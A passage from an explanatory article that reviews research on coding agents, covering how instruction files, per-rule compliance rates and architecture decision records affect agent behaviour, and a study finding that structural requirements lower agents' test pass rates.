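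Automating checks where possible seems to help. Ghimire and Damian cite a project that checked its architecture whenever someone submitted code, and whose developers fixed the violations before each release. In another industrial study they cite, developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. Architects there often changed the model of the system to fit the code.

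### Whether rules and records change what agents do

Trials of instruction files have produced mixed results. In the research that Ghimire and Damian review, one study found that the files reduced agents' running time and output, while others found that they raised costs with little or no gain in completed tasks. Agents followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from general project overviews. The most useful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Agents complied less as a session went on.

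Average compliance can also hide large differences between instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined instructions one at a time and found that compliance rates clustered strongly at two extremes. An average of 50% could mean that agents almost always follow half of the rules and almost never follow the rest. A team that cares about one rule therefore learns more from testing that rule than from an average.

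Evidence on decision records is thinner. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which language models were good at detecting violations of ADRs when the decision was visible in the code. A violation of a package ban is much easier to see in code than a missing deletion job. They also cite a trial in which an architecture document helped a model write code that fitted the intended design. *One Size Fits All?* (2026) compares how well people understand and use ADR templates, not whether the records improve the software. None of these studies measured how many unwanted choices reviewers caught when given a decision record.

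Rules can also make agents perform worse. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which added structural requirements lowered the share of tests that agents passed by 27 percentage points on average. The original paper, *Constraint Decay* by Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), reports a drop of 30 points for the more capable combinations of model and agent software. In 80 tasks, agents built the same web service in one of eight frameworks. The least constrained tasks let them choose the structure and the database, while the most constrained required a layered structure, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it.

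The 30-point loss includes runs that scored zero because the code broke a structural requirement. Without that penalty, the loss was 28 points, so most of it came from programs that did not work properly. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the pass rate by 19.3 points, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring the layered structure by 9.1. Requiring a library for database access made almost no difference. In one model's 194 failed runs, the researchers classed 71% of the failures as faulty logic and only 1% as a violated requirement.

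A program that must use PostgreSQL is harder to build than one that can store data in any convenient way, whether or not the requirement is written down, so these results do not show that recording a decision makes agents worse. The shop already uses PostgreSQL, so a rule to keep using it adds little work. Dente and colleagues also tested 20 tasks in existing projects that had these structures. Success rates ranged from 13% to 55%, but without simpler versions of the same projects to compare, the researchers could not tell how much the structures affected the rates. Newer models would probably do better.

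The experiment shows that agents can break something else while obeying a rule, as Sagenschneider's agents did in the Spring version of the pet clinic. So when the shop adds a rule about storage, it should rerun all its export tests, including those that check what happens when a query fails or a stranger tries the link.
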